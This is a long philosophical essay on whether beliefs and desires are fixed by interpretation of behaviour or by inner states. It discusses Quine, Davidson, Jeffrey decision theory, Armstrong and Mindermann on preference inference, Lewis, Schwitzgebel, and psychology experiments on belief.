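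The linguist might point to a rabbit's ears and then to its tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes suggests that the word means the whole animal, but only if he has correctly translated "is the same as". If that phrase actually means "belongs to the same animal as", "gavagai" could mean a rabbit part and people would still say yes. Quine thought the linguist could always save an odd translation of one word by adjusting his translations of others.

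Rawling quotes Quine's conclusion that translation is "indeterminate in principle relative to the totality of speech dispositions", and compares this to the way scientific data fit many different theories. Quine thought translation was worse off than physics, where one of the rival theories may still be true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, he concluded that we should give up our traditional idea of meaning. Byrne points out that the translator could be God without affecting the argument, which depends only on whether dispositions to behave fix what words mean. He thinks Quine assumed that nothing else could fix meaning because Quine was a verificationist, and a realist has no reason to share that assumption.

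The rabbit example is also less alarming than it looks, because "Gavagai!" is true in the same circumstances whichever translation the linguist chooses. In a passage that the reference site EncycloSearch quotes, Quine says the serious thesis is the stronger one that translations diverge in ways that remain "unreconciled even at the level of the whole sentence".

Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would remain, but compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. A room's temperature can be given as 68°F or 20°C, and both are correct. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, states the indeterminacy thesis as the claim that every language has indefinitely many "fundamentally different yet equally correct interpretations". If Davidson's comparison is apt, the interpretations are equally correct but not fundamentally different.

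Two interpretations differ only in notation if we can translate everything in one into the other without any disagreement. The Fahrenheit and Celsius scales agree about which of two rooms is warmer, and about whether the kitchen has warmed up by more than the hall. They can appear to disagree about whether one room is twice as hot as another, but only because they put zero in different places. Degrees of belief can be rescaled in a similar way. *Realism and representations in decision theory* gives the example of replacing each probability $p$ with $9p+1$, so that certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. If we also adjust the rule for combining beliefs with desires, we predict the same choices and rank the person's beliefs in the same order of confidence.

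By contrast, interpreting Kurt's "Es regnet" as "it is raining" conflicts with interpreting it as "water is falling". When he says it about a lawn sprinkler, he is right only on the second interpretation, and a change of scale won't remove that conflict.

### One set of preferences, two states of mind

Richard Jeffrey's theory of decision contains conflicts of this second kind. Jeffrey, an American philosopher, gave every proposition both a probability $P$ and a desirability $D$, which we can think of as how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If $X$ and $Y$ can't both be true, the desirability of "$X$ or $Y$" is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities:

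$$D(X\text{ or }Y)=\frac{P(X)D(X)+P(Y)D(Y)}{P(X)+P(Y)}.$$

A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", is no news, so we can set its desirability at 0. A person prefers $X$ to $Y$ when $D(X)$ is greater than $D(Y)$.

We might hope that a complete list of someone's preferences would determine both her probabilities and her desirabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that it usually doesn't, and *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* also credits the result to Kurt Gödel. As Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem, if $P$ and $D$ fit a person's preferences, so do

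$$P'(X)=P(X)\,(1+cD(X)),\qquad D'(X)=\frac{aD(X)}{1+cD(X)},$$

provided that $a$ is positive and $1+cD(X)$ is positive for every proposition $X$. Multiplying the two formulas gives $P'(X)D'(X)=aP(X)D(X)$, from which it follows that the averaging rule still holds. And whenever $D$ goes up, $D'$ goes up too, so no preference changes.

Suppose the woman with the umbrella thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and gives rain a desirability of −1 and dry weather a desirability of +1. She also regards the weather as independent of whether she takes the umbrella. The table shows what happens when $c=0.5$ and $a=1$.

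| Proposition | $P$ | $D$ | $P'$ | $D'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| Dry | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Rain, and she has the umbrella | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.19 | −0.67 |
| Rain, and she doesn't | 0.25 | −1.50 | 0.06 | −6.00 |
| Dry, and she has the umbrella | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dry, and she doesn't | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| She takes the umbrella | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
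| She leaves it | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.46 | −0.16 |

Both interpretations rank all eight propositions in the same order, and on both she prefers to take the umbrella. But on the second, she thinks rain is a third as likely as dry weather, and she minds rain more than she does on the first.

Changing $a$ alone would only change the unit of desirability. Schwarz compares arguing over such choices to arguing about whether temperature is really in Celsius or in Fahrenheit. Changing $c$ changes more than the unit, because the woman who found rain as likely as dry weather now finds it less likely. More generally, Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a proof that any two different probability functions over the infinitely many propositions in Jeffrey's theory must differ on which of some pair of propositions is more probable. So Davidson's comparison with thermometers fails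 for changes to $c$.

The preferences still determine some of the probabilities. If the woman doesn't care how a certain coin lands, "heads" has a desirability of 0, and the formula gives it the same probability whatever $c$ is. She does care about rain, so her probability for rain can vary with $c$. This helps explain why Ramsey's method, which Davidson borrowed, starts with an event that the subject doesn't care about in itself.

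Other decision theories can rule out more interpretations because they use more preferences, including preferences between gambles that attach any outcome to any event. We could ask the woman to imagine that a fair coin will determine tomorrow's weather, with rain on heads and a dry day on tails. On the first interpretation, this gamble is worth $0.5(-1)+0.5(1)=0$, so she is indifferent between it and leaving the weather alone. On the second, it is worth $0.5(-2)+0.5(0.67)$, or about −0.67, so she would rather leave the weather alone. We could therefore tell from her answer which interpretation is right. But, as Broome says, a coin can't determine the weather, and Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that nobody has to imagine that it could.

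Within Jeffrey's own theory, the probabilities are unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. A positive $c$ would then make $1+cD(X)$ negative for a sufficiently bad $X$, and a negative $c$ would do the same for a sufficiently good one, so $c$ must be 0. In the table, the worst outcome has a desirability of −1.5 and the best has 1.2, which allows any $c$ between about −0.83 and 0.67. It is hard to say what sort of person would have preferences without limits. Broome notes that she would have no best or worst prospect, but that the same is true of some people whose preferences are limited.

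Real people are even further from having a unique interpretation than the woman in the table. The theorem takes her preferences as given, and she has preferences about infinitely many propositions, most of which she could never choose between. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, object that Lewis needs a theorem of this sort to derive Karl's beliefs from his behaviour. Elliott replies that Lewis never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs. Elliott takes the theorems to show that they don't, because the theorems yield a unique interpretation only under conditions that ordinary people don't meet.

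### Wanting to get wet and planning badly

Jeffrey's theory assumes that people act sensibly on their beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat a person as having a reward function $R$, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy $\pi$ specifies what she will do in every situation. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. A pair $(p,R)$ fits her behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$.

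They also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more watching couldn't help. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since we can always choose a planner that produces this policy whatever the person wants. The woman's habits with umbrellas are therefore compatible with all of the following.

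| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To stay dry | Sensibly, with some lapses |
| To get soaked | By choosing just as she would if she wanted to stay dry |
| Nothing | By doing what she does regardless of what she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | By taking whichever action is most rewarding at once |
| Not to do what she does at each moment | By taking whichever action is least rewarding at once |

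Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest hypothesis doesn't rule out the last four pairs, silly as they seem. The paper measures a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits gives us the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Describing any of the pairs in the last three rows takes almost nothing beyond the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair that fits can be. The second row is the first with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the first.

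There are two qualifications. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and we could invent a language in which the sensible description of the woman was the shortest. The result therefore holds only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones can. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the silly ones. They support this by pointing out how much detail the sensible pair would need. For example, people will pay more for something if they have just seen a high number, and a full account of the planner would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Somebody who wanted to help the woman, and had only her behaviour and a preference for simpler explanations to go on, still couldn't tell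 whether to give her an umbrella or take one away from her.

In practice, we hand her the umbrella. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Davidson would recognise them as charity, but the theorem doesn't show that charity is part of what makes someone a believer. A realist can say that evolution has given us a theory of human minds that happens to be roughly true. Armstrong and Mindermann write as though the woman has a true reward function that her behaviour doesn't reveal.

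### What the interpretivist can do about ties

Some interpretivists accept that more than one interpretation can fit equally well. Lewis thought that if several interpretations of Karl tied for best, it would be indeterminate which was true. He didn't expect common sense to settle every strange case. Byrne says that when interpretations tie, an ideal interpreter should treat two physically identical people in identical surroundings alike. She should say that it is indeterminate whether either of them believes it will rain, rather than that one does and the other doesn't.

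On this view, the woman in the table definitely prefers dry weather and definitely thinks the coin has an even chance of landing heads, but there is no fact about whether she thinks rain is as likely as not. That seems tolerable if she has never thought about the chance of rain, but it is harder to accept if she has just told a friend that it is fifty-fifty. An interpreter could keep the second interpretation by saying that she was lying or meant something else by "fifty-fifty", but the interpreter would need a reason to say so.

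This suggests using a stronger principle of charity. On the second interpretation, the woman thinks that the chance of rain is 0.35 if she takes her umbrella and 0.14 if she doesn't. That would be a strange belief unless she thinks she picks up signs of rain without noticing them. Of the interpretations that the formula allows with these numbers, only the original has her treating the weather and the umbrella as independent. So requiring her beliefs to be reasonable can rule out some interpretations that fit her preferences equally well.

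Lewis relied on requirements like this. According to Elliott, he distinguished principles of fit, which connect attitudes with their typical causes and effects, from principles of humanity, which limit what we can sensibly take someone to believe or want. He expected the principles of fit alone to leave content very badly underdetermined. One of his examples of what the principles of humanity rule out is a basic craving for a saucer of mud. These limits can only be presumptions, because some people do want peculiar things.

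Lewis also thought that some contents are more natural than others, and so more suitable as things to believe or want. Suppose we say that a man wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If he knows that he was born on a Tuesday, he will look after his health exactly like anyone else. Even if he carried on as before when shown evidence that he was born on a Monday, an interpreter could say that the evidence hadn't convinced him, and could go on adjusting his beliefs to fit the odd desire. Lewis's constraint lets us reject this interpretation because the content of the desire is so unnatural.

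But it isn't obvious why a person's thoughts should be about natural things. Lewis answers that this presumption belongs to our common-sense theory of persons, and so helps to define what we mean by belief and desire. An interpretivist who accepts this no longer holds that making sense of behaviour is all that determines what a person thinks, because the constraint applies to contents directly, whatever the person does. Elliott regards naturalness as a fairly minor part of Lewis's view, mainly useful for breaking ties between interpretations.

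Robbie Williams gives a more systematic answer in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), which builds up content in three layers. The first contains perceptions and intentions. Very roughly, a perceptual state is about whatever it has the function of responding to, and an intention is about whatever it has the function of bringing about. The second contains beliefs and desires. The correct interpretation of these is the one that makes the person most reasonable, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. The third contains words, which get their meaning from the thoughts people conventionally use them to express.

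Williams designed the second layer to exclude interpretations that are coherent but absurd. On one such interpretation, the woman believes that nothing exists outside a bubble surrounding her path through life. Everything she sees and touches is inside the bubble, so we can adjust the desires we attribute to her until all her actions serve them. She posts a letter because she wants it to drop into the box, and has no opinion about a friend who might read it. Her beliefs obey the laws of probability, and she always does what she expects to be best. Williams objects that these beliefs, though consistent, would be unreasonable for someone with her experience, who has every reason to think that the world continues beyond what she can see.

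Elliott doubts that a person's options can be settled before her beliefs and desires. He takes from Williams the example of an "option-fatalist", who is always certain that there is only one thing she can do, and then does it. We can make sense of anything a person does by supposing that she saw no alternative. We would naturally object that nobody with ordinary experience would have such beliefs, but if her options have to be fixed first, we can't yet appeal to her beliefs. Elliott thinks Lewis was right to settle options, beliefs and desires together. If we look for the most reasonable interpretation, we may also wrongly suppose that a man who flatters himself about his driving has subtle evidence that he drives well.

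### Whether looking inside would help

A realist's simpler suggestion is to look inside the woman's brain. Perhaps one part of it tracks how likely things are and another tracks how good they would be. If the first part registers rain and dry weather as equally likely, the first interpretation in the table is right and the second is wrong. If we found a stored goal and a separate mechanism that searched for ways of achieving it, we could reject the idea that she wants nothing and only carries out the movements.

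This would work only if her brain keeps likelihood and value separate when it ranks her options. It might not, and then the realist would have no inner fact to appeal to and would have to accept the same indeterminacy as the interpretivist.

Even when a brain is well organised, its mechanisms alone don't settle which attitudes its parts correspond to. Suppose scientists find a mechanism in a woman's brain that gives every option a number and always picks the option with the lowest. They could say that the numbers measure how much she wants each option and that she perversely chooses what she wants least, or that the numbers measure how much she dislikes each option and that she sensibly chooses what she dislikes least. Engineers often make a similar switch between maximising rewards and minimising penalties without changing the machinery. The second description seems obviously better, but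 only because we assume that people normally pursue what they want. A functionalist will say that this is part of what "wanting" means. If so, functionalism also relies on a principle that links attitudes to sensible action, though a much weaker one than Davidson's charity.

The same difficulty arises in Quine's rabbit example. If rabbits reliably trigger an inner symbol in a speaker, then undetached rabbit parts do too, since the two are always present together. Fodor's appeal to lawful connections doesn't obviously favour one interpretation over the other, and neither does Millikan's appeal to past success, because anyone who has caught a rabbit has also caught its parts. Realists can try to decide between the interpretations by examining how the symbol combines with others, such as those for "same" and "one". But they then have to explain what fixes the meanings of those symbols, and Quine's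 linguist had the same problem with the spoken words.

Suppose two women would act alike in every circumstance, and their brains record likelihood and value separately. One brain records a 50% chance of rain, while the other records a 25% chance but rates rain as correspondingly worse. A realist says the women disagree about how likely rain is, but an interpretivist who goes by behaviour alone has to say they don't.

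## Whether attitudes cause behaviour, and what psychology finds

The woman with the umbrella might have two reasons for taking it: she expects rain, and she knows that a friend wants it back. Either reason would be enough, but she might take it only because of the rain. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson asked what makes it true that someone acted for one reason and not for another they also had. Both reasons make sense of what she did, so something else must distinguish the one she acted on. Davidson's answer was that she acted on the reason that caused her to take the umbrella, which here is her expectation of rain.

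This is the causal theory of action, on which someone acts for a reason when a belief and a desire that make sense of the action also cause it. Davidson defended it although he was an interpretivist, but his view was more guarded than its reputation, as Curry (2018) points out in *Beliefs as inner causes*. Davidson thought of beliefs as dispositional states, and a state that has lasted for years can't by itself explain why someone moved at a particular moment. He thought that when we cite a belief, we assume that some event set the action off, such as noticing or remembering something. The woman has believed for years that umbrellas keep off rain, but she went to the hall stand when she noticed the clouds.

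Davidson soon saw that causation wasn't enough to make an action intentional. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. These thoughts unnerve him so much that his hands shake and he lets go. His belief and desire make sense of letting go, and they cause it, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson said that attitudes must cause an action in the right way, but despaired of spelling out what that way was.

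Peacocke later suggested that the details of an intentional movement must depend on the details of what the person intends. A climber who meant to let go slowly would open his hands slowly, whereas the way his hands shake does not depend on how he wants to move them. This explains why a climber who loses his grip because his hands shake does not let go intentionally. But Peacocke also imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions and stimulates his nerves to match. Although the man's movements then fit his intentions perfectly, it is still unclear whether he is acting.

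### Breaking because of the stone, breaking because of the brittleness

Ryle had an account of "because" that doesn't require inner causes. We can say that a glass broke because a stone hit it, or because it was brittle. The first explanation gives the event that caused the glass to break. The second describes the glass as something that shatters when hit. Ryle thought that explanations of behaviour by belief were of the second sort.

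Curry connects this with the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation. One event produces another when it brings the other about through some process, as the stone does. One event depends on another when it wouldn't have happened without the other. If a neighbour forgets to water a plant and it dies, its death depends on her forgetting, though her forgetting did nothing to the plant. Everyone in this debate except the eliminativists can agree that the woman's action depends on her belief. They disagree about whether her belief, or an event closely connected with it, must also produce the action.

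Curry argues that Davidson's case of two reasons doesn't show that attitudes must cause behaviour. In his example, Patrick, a graduate student, goes to the fridge for a bottle of Soylent, a meal-replacement drink. He thinks it is both filling and delicious, but today he fetches it because it is filling. Curry replies that this describes the action too thinly. Patrick is fetching the bottle hungrily rather than greedily, and this manifests the dispositions that belong to thinking the drink filling. A follower of Davidson will suspect that "hungrily" already refers to a cause, because fetching the bottle hungrily may look exactly like fetching it greedily. But the two can differ in what Patrick would have done in other circumstances. If the bottle had held something tasty but not filling, he might have gone out for a sandwich.

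Backup reasons make this harder. Suppose that if the woman hadn't expected rain, she would have thought of her friend and taken the umbrella anyway. Her taking it then doesn't depend on her expecting rain, though that is why she took it. An interpretivist has to look for subtler differences, such as what she would have answered if someone had stopped her at the door, or whether she would have paused on hearing that the forecast had changed. There will nearly always be some. If there were none, a realist would still say that one of the two thoughts caused her to take the umbrella, while an interpretivist would have to say that there was no fact about which reason she acted on. The interpretivist's answer is made more plausible by the fact that people with two good reasons for doing something often can't say which one moved them. But we would also expect this if there were a fact that they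 didn't know.

### Can interpretivists say that beliefs are causes?

Davidson held that attitudes depend on interpretation and that mental events cause movements. He combined these claims by arguing that mental events are physical events. The woman's noticing the clouds causes her arm to move. Wherever one event causes another, he thought, a strict law covers the two under some description. But no strict law connects noticing, believing or wanting with the movements of matter, because we ascribe attitudes partly by asking what it would be reasonable to think, and that question has no place in physics. So the law must be a physical one, and her noticing the clouds must also have a physical description, presumably as some event in her brain. The argument identifies particular mental events with physical events, but it doesn't identify kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event, so another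 person's noticing the same clouds might be a quite different event in physical terms.

Dretske's example of a soprano illustrates the usual objection. She sings a high note and shatters a glass. The word she is singing has a meaning, but the glass would have shattered whatever the word meant. Similarly, if the electrical and chemical properties of the woman's noticing are all that make it move her arm, it seems not to matter that she noticed a sign of rain. Davidson replied that events cause one another however we describe them, and that it is a mistake to ask which of their properties were responsible. Few of his critics were satisfied. We do ask this about the soprano, and the answer is the pitch and loudness of the note.

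William Child accepts that we give causal explanations when we explain what people do by what they think, but he doesn't infer that each belief must be a separate component of the brain. We can learn that a man crashed because he was tired without supposing that his tiredness was a part of his brain.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit explained how this could work. Suppose water in a sealed glass flask boils and the flask cracks. One molecule struck the glass hard enough to break a bond and start the crack. But it is also correct to say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling, since boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling "programs" for the crack, as a computer program ensures that some circuits will do what is needed. In the same way, the woman's expectation of rain might ensure that something in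 her nervous system would move her hand to the umbrella, whichever neurons did it this time. Mölder uses program explanation to show how beliefs can be causally relevant on his theory, even though they consist in what is canonically ascribable to someone.

Jackson and Pettit accept that the molecule does the cracking. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued more generally that if physical events are already enough to produce a movement, a distinct mental property has nothing left to cause. On this objection, program explanation shows when it is useful to mention a belief, but the belief has no causal effect of its own.

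Another worry for interpretivists is that if the woman believes it will rain partly because she is disposed to take an umbrella, it seems empty to say that she took one because of that belief. Molière made fun of a doctor who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power of causing sleep. But explaining her action by her belief also connects taking the umbrella with bringing in the washing, and implies that she would have left the umbrella at home if she had heard a better forecast.

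Kim's objection applies to more than interpretivism. It would equally imply that boiling water and meandering rivers have no causal role, and it applies to Fodor, who thinks that an inner symbol has its effects because of its form and not directly because of its meaning. But Fodor, unlike the interpretivist, posits an identifiable inner item for each thought that affects what someone does. Whether people have such items is a question for psychology.

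### Experiments on stored beliefs

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2018 that psychologists have already found good evidence that beliefs exist. On their view, to believe something is to have a structured mental representation stored in the right way, and we can learn what the right way is from experiments on how people acquire, keep and change their beliefs.

Some of their evidence concerns structure. People sorting a pack of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes when they have to pick out the spades and clubs than when they have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by saying that people given the second instruction represent their task with two negations, which take time to process. In another experiment, people saw a sentence such as "If there is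 a 3 then there is an 8", followed by a 3 that flashed up too briefly to notice. They then responded more quickly to an 8. An unnoticed 8 didn't speed up their response to a 3, though it might have if the two numbers had merely become associated. This suggests that people can draw simple inferences automatically, from the form of what they have read.

Other evidence concerns how beliefs begin. Mandelbaum and Ballarini distinguish two theories, which they name after Descartes and Spinoza. On the Cartesian theory, we first understand a claim and then accept it, reject it or suspend judgement. On the Spinozan theory, we believe it as soon as we understand it, and rejecting it takes effort. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested this in 1990 by showing people invented facts about the Hopi language, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes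 a tone then sounded and they had to press a button. Later, they tended to remember false statements as true if the tone had interrupted them, but interruptions didn't make them remember true statements as false. This is what should happen if people believe every statement at first and the interruption stops them from rejecting the false ones.

Later work has made the Spinozan theory less secure. In 2005, Uri Hasson and colleagues pointed out that people have little reason to remember that a monishna isn't a star, since it could still be almost anything else. When they used statements that were informative when false, the interruptions no longer had this effect. In 2013, Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder found that people who knew in advance how reliable each source was were as good at remembering which statements were false as which were true.

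Beliefs can also outlast the evidence for them. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them scores unrelated to their answers, and then told them the scores were invented. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores did, though a fuller explanation that warned them about this tendency largely removed the effect. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on a related finding, the sleeper effect. Someone reads a persuasive message, learns that its source is unreliable and dismisses it, but finds it more convincing some weeks later. The natural explanation is that people store the message and the warning separately, and that the warning fades faster.

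The evidence for the sleeper effect is mixed. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald failed to produce it in seven experiments in 1974, and a 2004 review of many studies found it mainly when the warning came after the message and both had made a strong impression. Where it does occur, it is good evidence of separate inner records. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum go further and doubt that a mere disposition could grow stronger while nobody exercised it. But brittleness is a disposition, and a rubber band left in a drawer grows more brittle without anyone stretching it. It does so because something inside it changes, and psychologists will want to know what changes inside people when the sleeper effect occurs.

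They give most space to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter-turn at a time. The researchers then offered some students one dollar, and others twenty, to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5.

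| Students | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for twenty dollars | −0.05 |
| Lied for one dollar | +1.35 |

In a 1959 experiment, students who were paid one dollar to tell someone that dull tasks were enjoyable later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who were paid twenty dollars. Festinger thought that the students paid one dollar felt uneasy because, unlike twenty dollars, it was too little to justify the lie, and that they relieved the unease by coming to believe the tasks had been quite enjoyable. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this shows a psychological law about how beliefs affect one another, which a theory that treats beliefs as mere dispositions wouldn't explain.

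Daryl Bem offered a rival explanation in 1967 that an interpretivist might prefer. He described the experiment to other people, who predicted the pattern of ratings from the students' behaviour alone. Perhaps the students worked out their own opinions in the same way. A student who remembered praising the tasks for only a dollar would conclude that he must have liked them. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested this in 1974 by giving people a harmless pill before asking them to write an essay against their own opinion. Those who thought the pill would make them tense hardly changed their opinions, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. This result is hard to explain if they felt no discomfort and were only interpreting their own behaviour.

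Later research has cast doubt on these effects. In 2024, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a replication of the essay experiment by 39 laboratories with nearly 4,900 participants. Contrary to the prediction, people who felt free to refuse changed their opinions no more than people who felt they had no choice, though writing the essay did shift opinions more than writing about something neutral. There is even less support for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's claim that firm believers respond to contrary evidence by believing more strongly. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) couldn't produce this reaction on any of 52 political issues, with more than ten thousand people. The claim's most famous illustration was a flying-saucer group that supposedly redoubled its efforts after its prophecy failed, but in 2025 Thomas Kelly concluded from archives that the group had broken up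 and its leader had recanted.

The evidence for structured inner records is considerable, and stronger than the evidence for some of the laws that are supposed to govern them. If psychologists found that people had no such records, Fodor's theory would be false. Interpretivism is compatible with either result, because it makes no claim about how the brain produces sensible behaviour. A realist who uses findings about storage against interpretivism must also show that believing something consists in having it stored.

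One of Mandelbaum's own conclusions shows how much depends on this step. He thinks that if someone tells you dogs are made of paper, you believe it even while you reject it as absurd, because the representation has entered your memory and begun to affect your thinking. Even if future experiments proved him right about your memory, you would still laugh at the idea, feed your dog and let it out in the rain. An interpretivist could accept the experimental results and say that you never believed dogs were made of paper.

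Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that we should take belief to be whatever explains the psychological generalisations about it, as we would with anything else science studies. This is a reasonable policy, and it is how doctors came to identify polio with a virus. But psychologists found these generalisations by judging what people believed from what they said, how they rated things and how fast they pressed buttons. If the best explanation of the generalisations implies that everybody believes dogs are made of paper, we might decide that it explains something other than belief.

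### Believing something in some respects

Eric Schwitzgebel, the best-known recent defender of dispositionalism, takes that view. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), he says that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react as people who believe it typically do. You go to the fridge when you want a beer, say yes when someone asks whether there is any, and are surprised if you find none. It doesn't matter what mechanism makes you do these things. Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to feel surprise and to draw conclusions, so he isn't a behaviourist. His account doesn't mention an interpreter, so he isn't an interpretivist in Byrne's sense either. But he agrees with interpretivists that if someone fits the pattern of dispositions perfectly, nothing about what underlies it could show that they lack the belief.

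Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Most people are extraverted in some respects and not in others, and once we have described how someone behaves and feels at parties and at work, there is no further question about whether they are really an extravert. Schwitzgebel thinks many beliefs are like this. A man says that women and men are equally intelligent, feels sure of it and would defend it in a debate. But he is surprised when a woman says something clever in a meeting, and it takes more evidence to convince him that a woman is clever than that a man is. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing.

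Forgetting is a less contentious case. At college, Schwitzgebel could easily recall the surname of his roommate's best friend. Over the years it would have become harder to recall, though he could still have picked it out from a list, and eventually he would not have recognised it. It seems arbitrary to choose a day on which he stopped believing that this was the man's name. Similarly, developmental psychologists argue about the age at which children learn that other people can have false beliefs. Those who favour an early age dismiss the harder tests as too demanding, while those who favour a later age dismiss the easier ones as too lenient. If children acquire this belief gradually, good tests should give different ages.

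Schwitzgebel argues that these cases are awkward for representationalists, who identify beliefs with stored representations, because it is hard to see how a representation could be half stored. They can say that the man in the meeting has stored both that women are as intelligent as men and that they aren't. Schwitzgebel replies that nobody would understand this until we explained in which respects the man behaves like an egalitarian and in which he doesn't, and that this explanation is already the dispositionalist's description. He also thinks it is unproven that people have an inner representation with the right content for every belief. He compares assuming they do to insisting that every extravert must have an internal switch set to "E" because we couldn't otherwise explain extraverted behaviour. He accepts that such representations may exist but says we shouldn't define belief by them.

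Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that in-between cases are of several different kinds, which only a theory of inner states can tell apart. In the case of the forgotten name, the memory is still there but has become hard to reach. Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religious belief in debates, where the arguments against it sway him. He has conflicting beliefs, and his surroundings determine which one guides him. Ben, who reads an email saying that a bridge is closed and next morning drives towards it as usual, may be following a habit without using the new information. Each person does partly fit a pattern, but saying so adds very little. To help Ben, for example, we would put a note on his steering wheel, which would do nothing for Antonio.

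This is a good reason to investigate what goes on inside people, and Schwitzgebel could agree with it. The two sides are closer than they appear on what belief is. Moore and Botterill allow that there may be no definite answer to whether Ben believed that the bridge was closed. They distinguish having a representation from what someone really believes "at the personal level", which they say can be vague. But if someone can have the representation without its being settled that he has the belief, then, as Schwitzgebel argued, there is more to believing than having the representation.

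Their other objection is that what a belief makes someone do depends on everything else in her mind, as Chisholm showed with Jones and his aunt. A woman who believes that it is half past six in the morning may go back to sleep or leap out of bed to catch a train. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena may never act on that belief except to answer a quiz question. Moore and Botterill conclude that most beliefs have no typical manifestations. They think that Schwitzgebel chooses examples like beer in the fridge, where common preferences make the effects easy to predict. They say that defining a belief by its effects is like defining the distance between two towns by how long it would take to travel between them by every possible means of transport.

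Schwitzgebel can answer part of this. His dispositions can mention desires, as in "if she wants to catch the train, she gets up", because he isn't trying to define mental terms by non-mental ones. Moore and Botterill say that a complete list of these dispositions would be hopelessly long and varied. That alone doesn't make his account wrong, but something must explain why getting up in one case and going back to sleep in another both belong on the list for the same belief. A realist will say that the same piece of stored information helps to cause both. Curry, who defends Ryle on this point, says that they all make sense for someone who takes the world to be that way. His answer seems right as far as it goes, but a dispositionalist who relies on the idea of making sense has moved some way towards interpretivism.

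### Whether ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes

Fodor took it as obvious that everyday psychology treats beliefs as inner causes, and many psychologists agree. Curry looked for the psychologists' evidence and found that they mostly cite Davidson. By about the age of four, most children can say that someone will look for an object where she wrongly believes it to be. This shows that children understand that people act on how they take things to be, but it doesn't show that they think of a belief as part of a mechanism. As far as Curry could discover, nobody had designed an experiment to find out whether adults think of beliefs that way.

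He thinks research on how people explain behaviour slightly supports the opposite view. Bertram Malle found that people explain accidents and involuntary movements by causes, but explain intentional actions by what the agent believed, wanted or valued. The more intentional an action seems, the more likely people are to give such reasons. Young children make a similar distinction. They explained physically caused movements in physical terms, and nearly always explained intended actions in psychological terms. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that when people explain something by its purpose, they judge causes by whether the effect depended on them, and care less about whether anything passed from cause to effect.

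This last result gives Curry less support than he suggests. Lombrozo asked people whether agents had caused certain outcomes, and they gave similar ratings to two agents who had acted intentionally, though only one was connected to the outcome by a physical process. That concerns the link between an action and its outcome, whereas Davidson was discussing the link between a belief and an action. Malle himself says that people regard reasons as bringing about a decision to act. Curry replies that Malle offers no data for this and refers readers to Davidson, but he concedes that his own review doesn't show Davidson's conclusion to be false. His claim is about how people use talk of belief in practice, and he allows that many people, if asked for a theory, would say that beliefs are causes inside the head.

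Posłajko disagrees with him. According to *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, Posłajko sees no substantial difference between how we use causal language about people and how we use it elsewhere. "She left because she thought he was lying" works just like "the pipe burst because it froze". As Kalis explains in *The Folk Are Doing Fine*, Posłajko thinks that the everyday concept attributes "internal, causally active states" to people, and that this is a serious mistake in the concept. So he accepts Fodor's description of common sense but denies that the states it describes are real.

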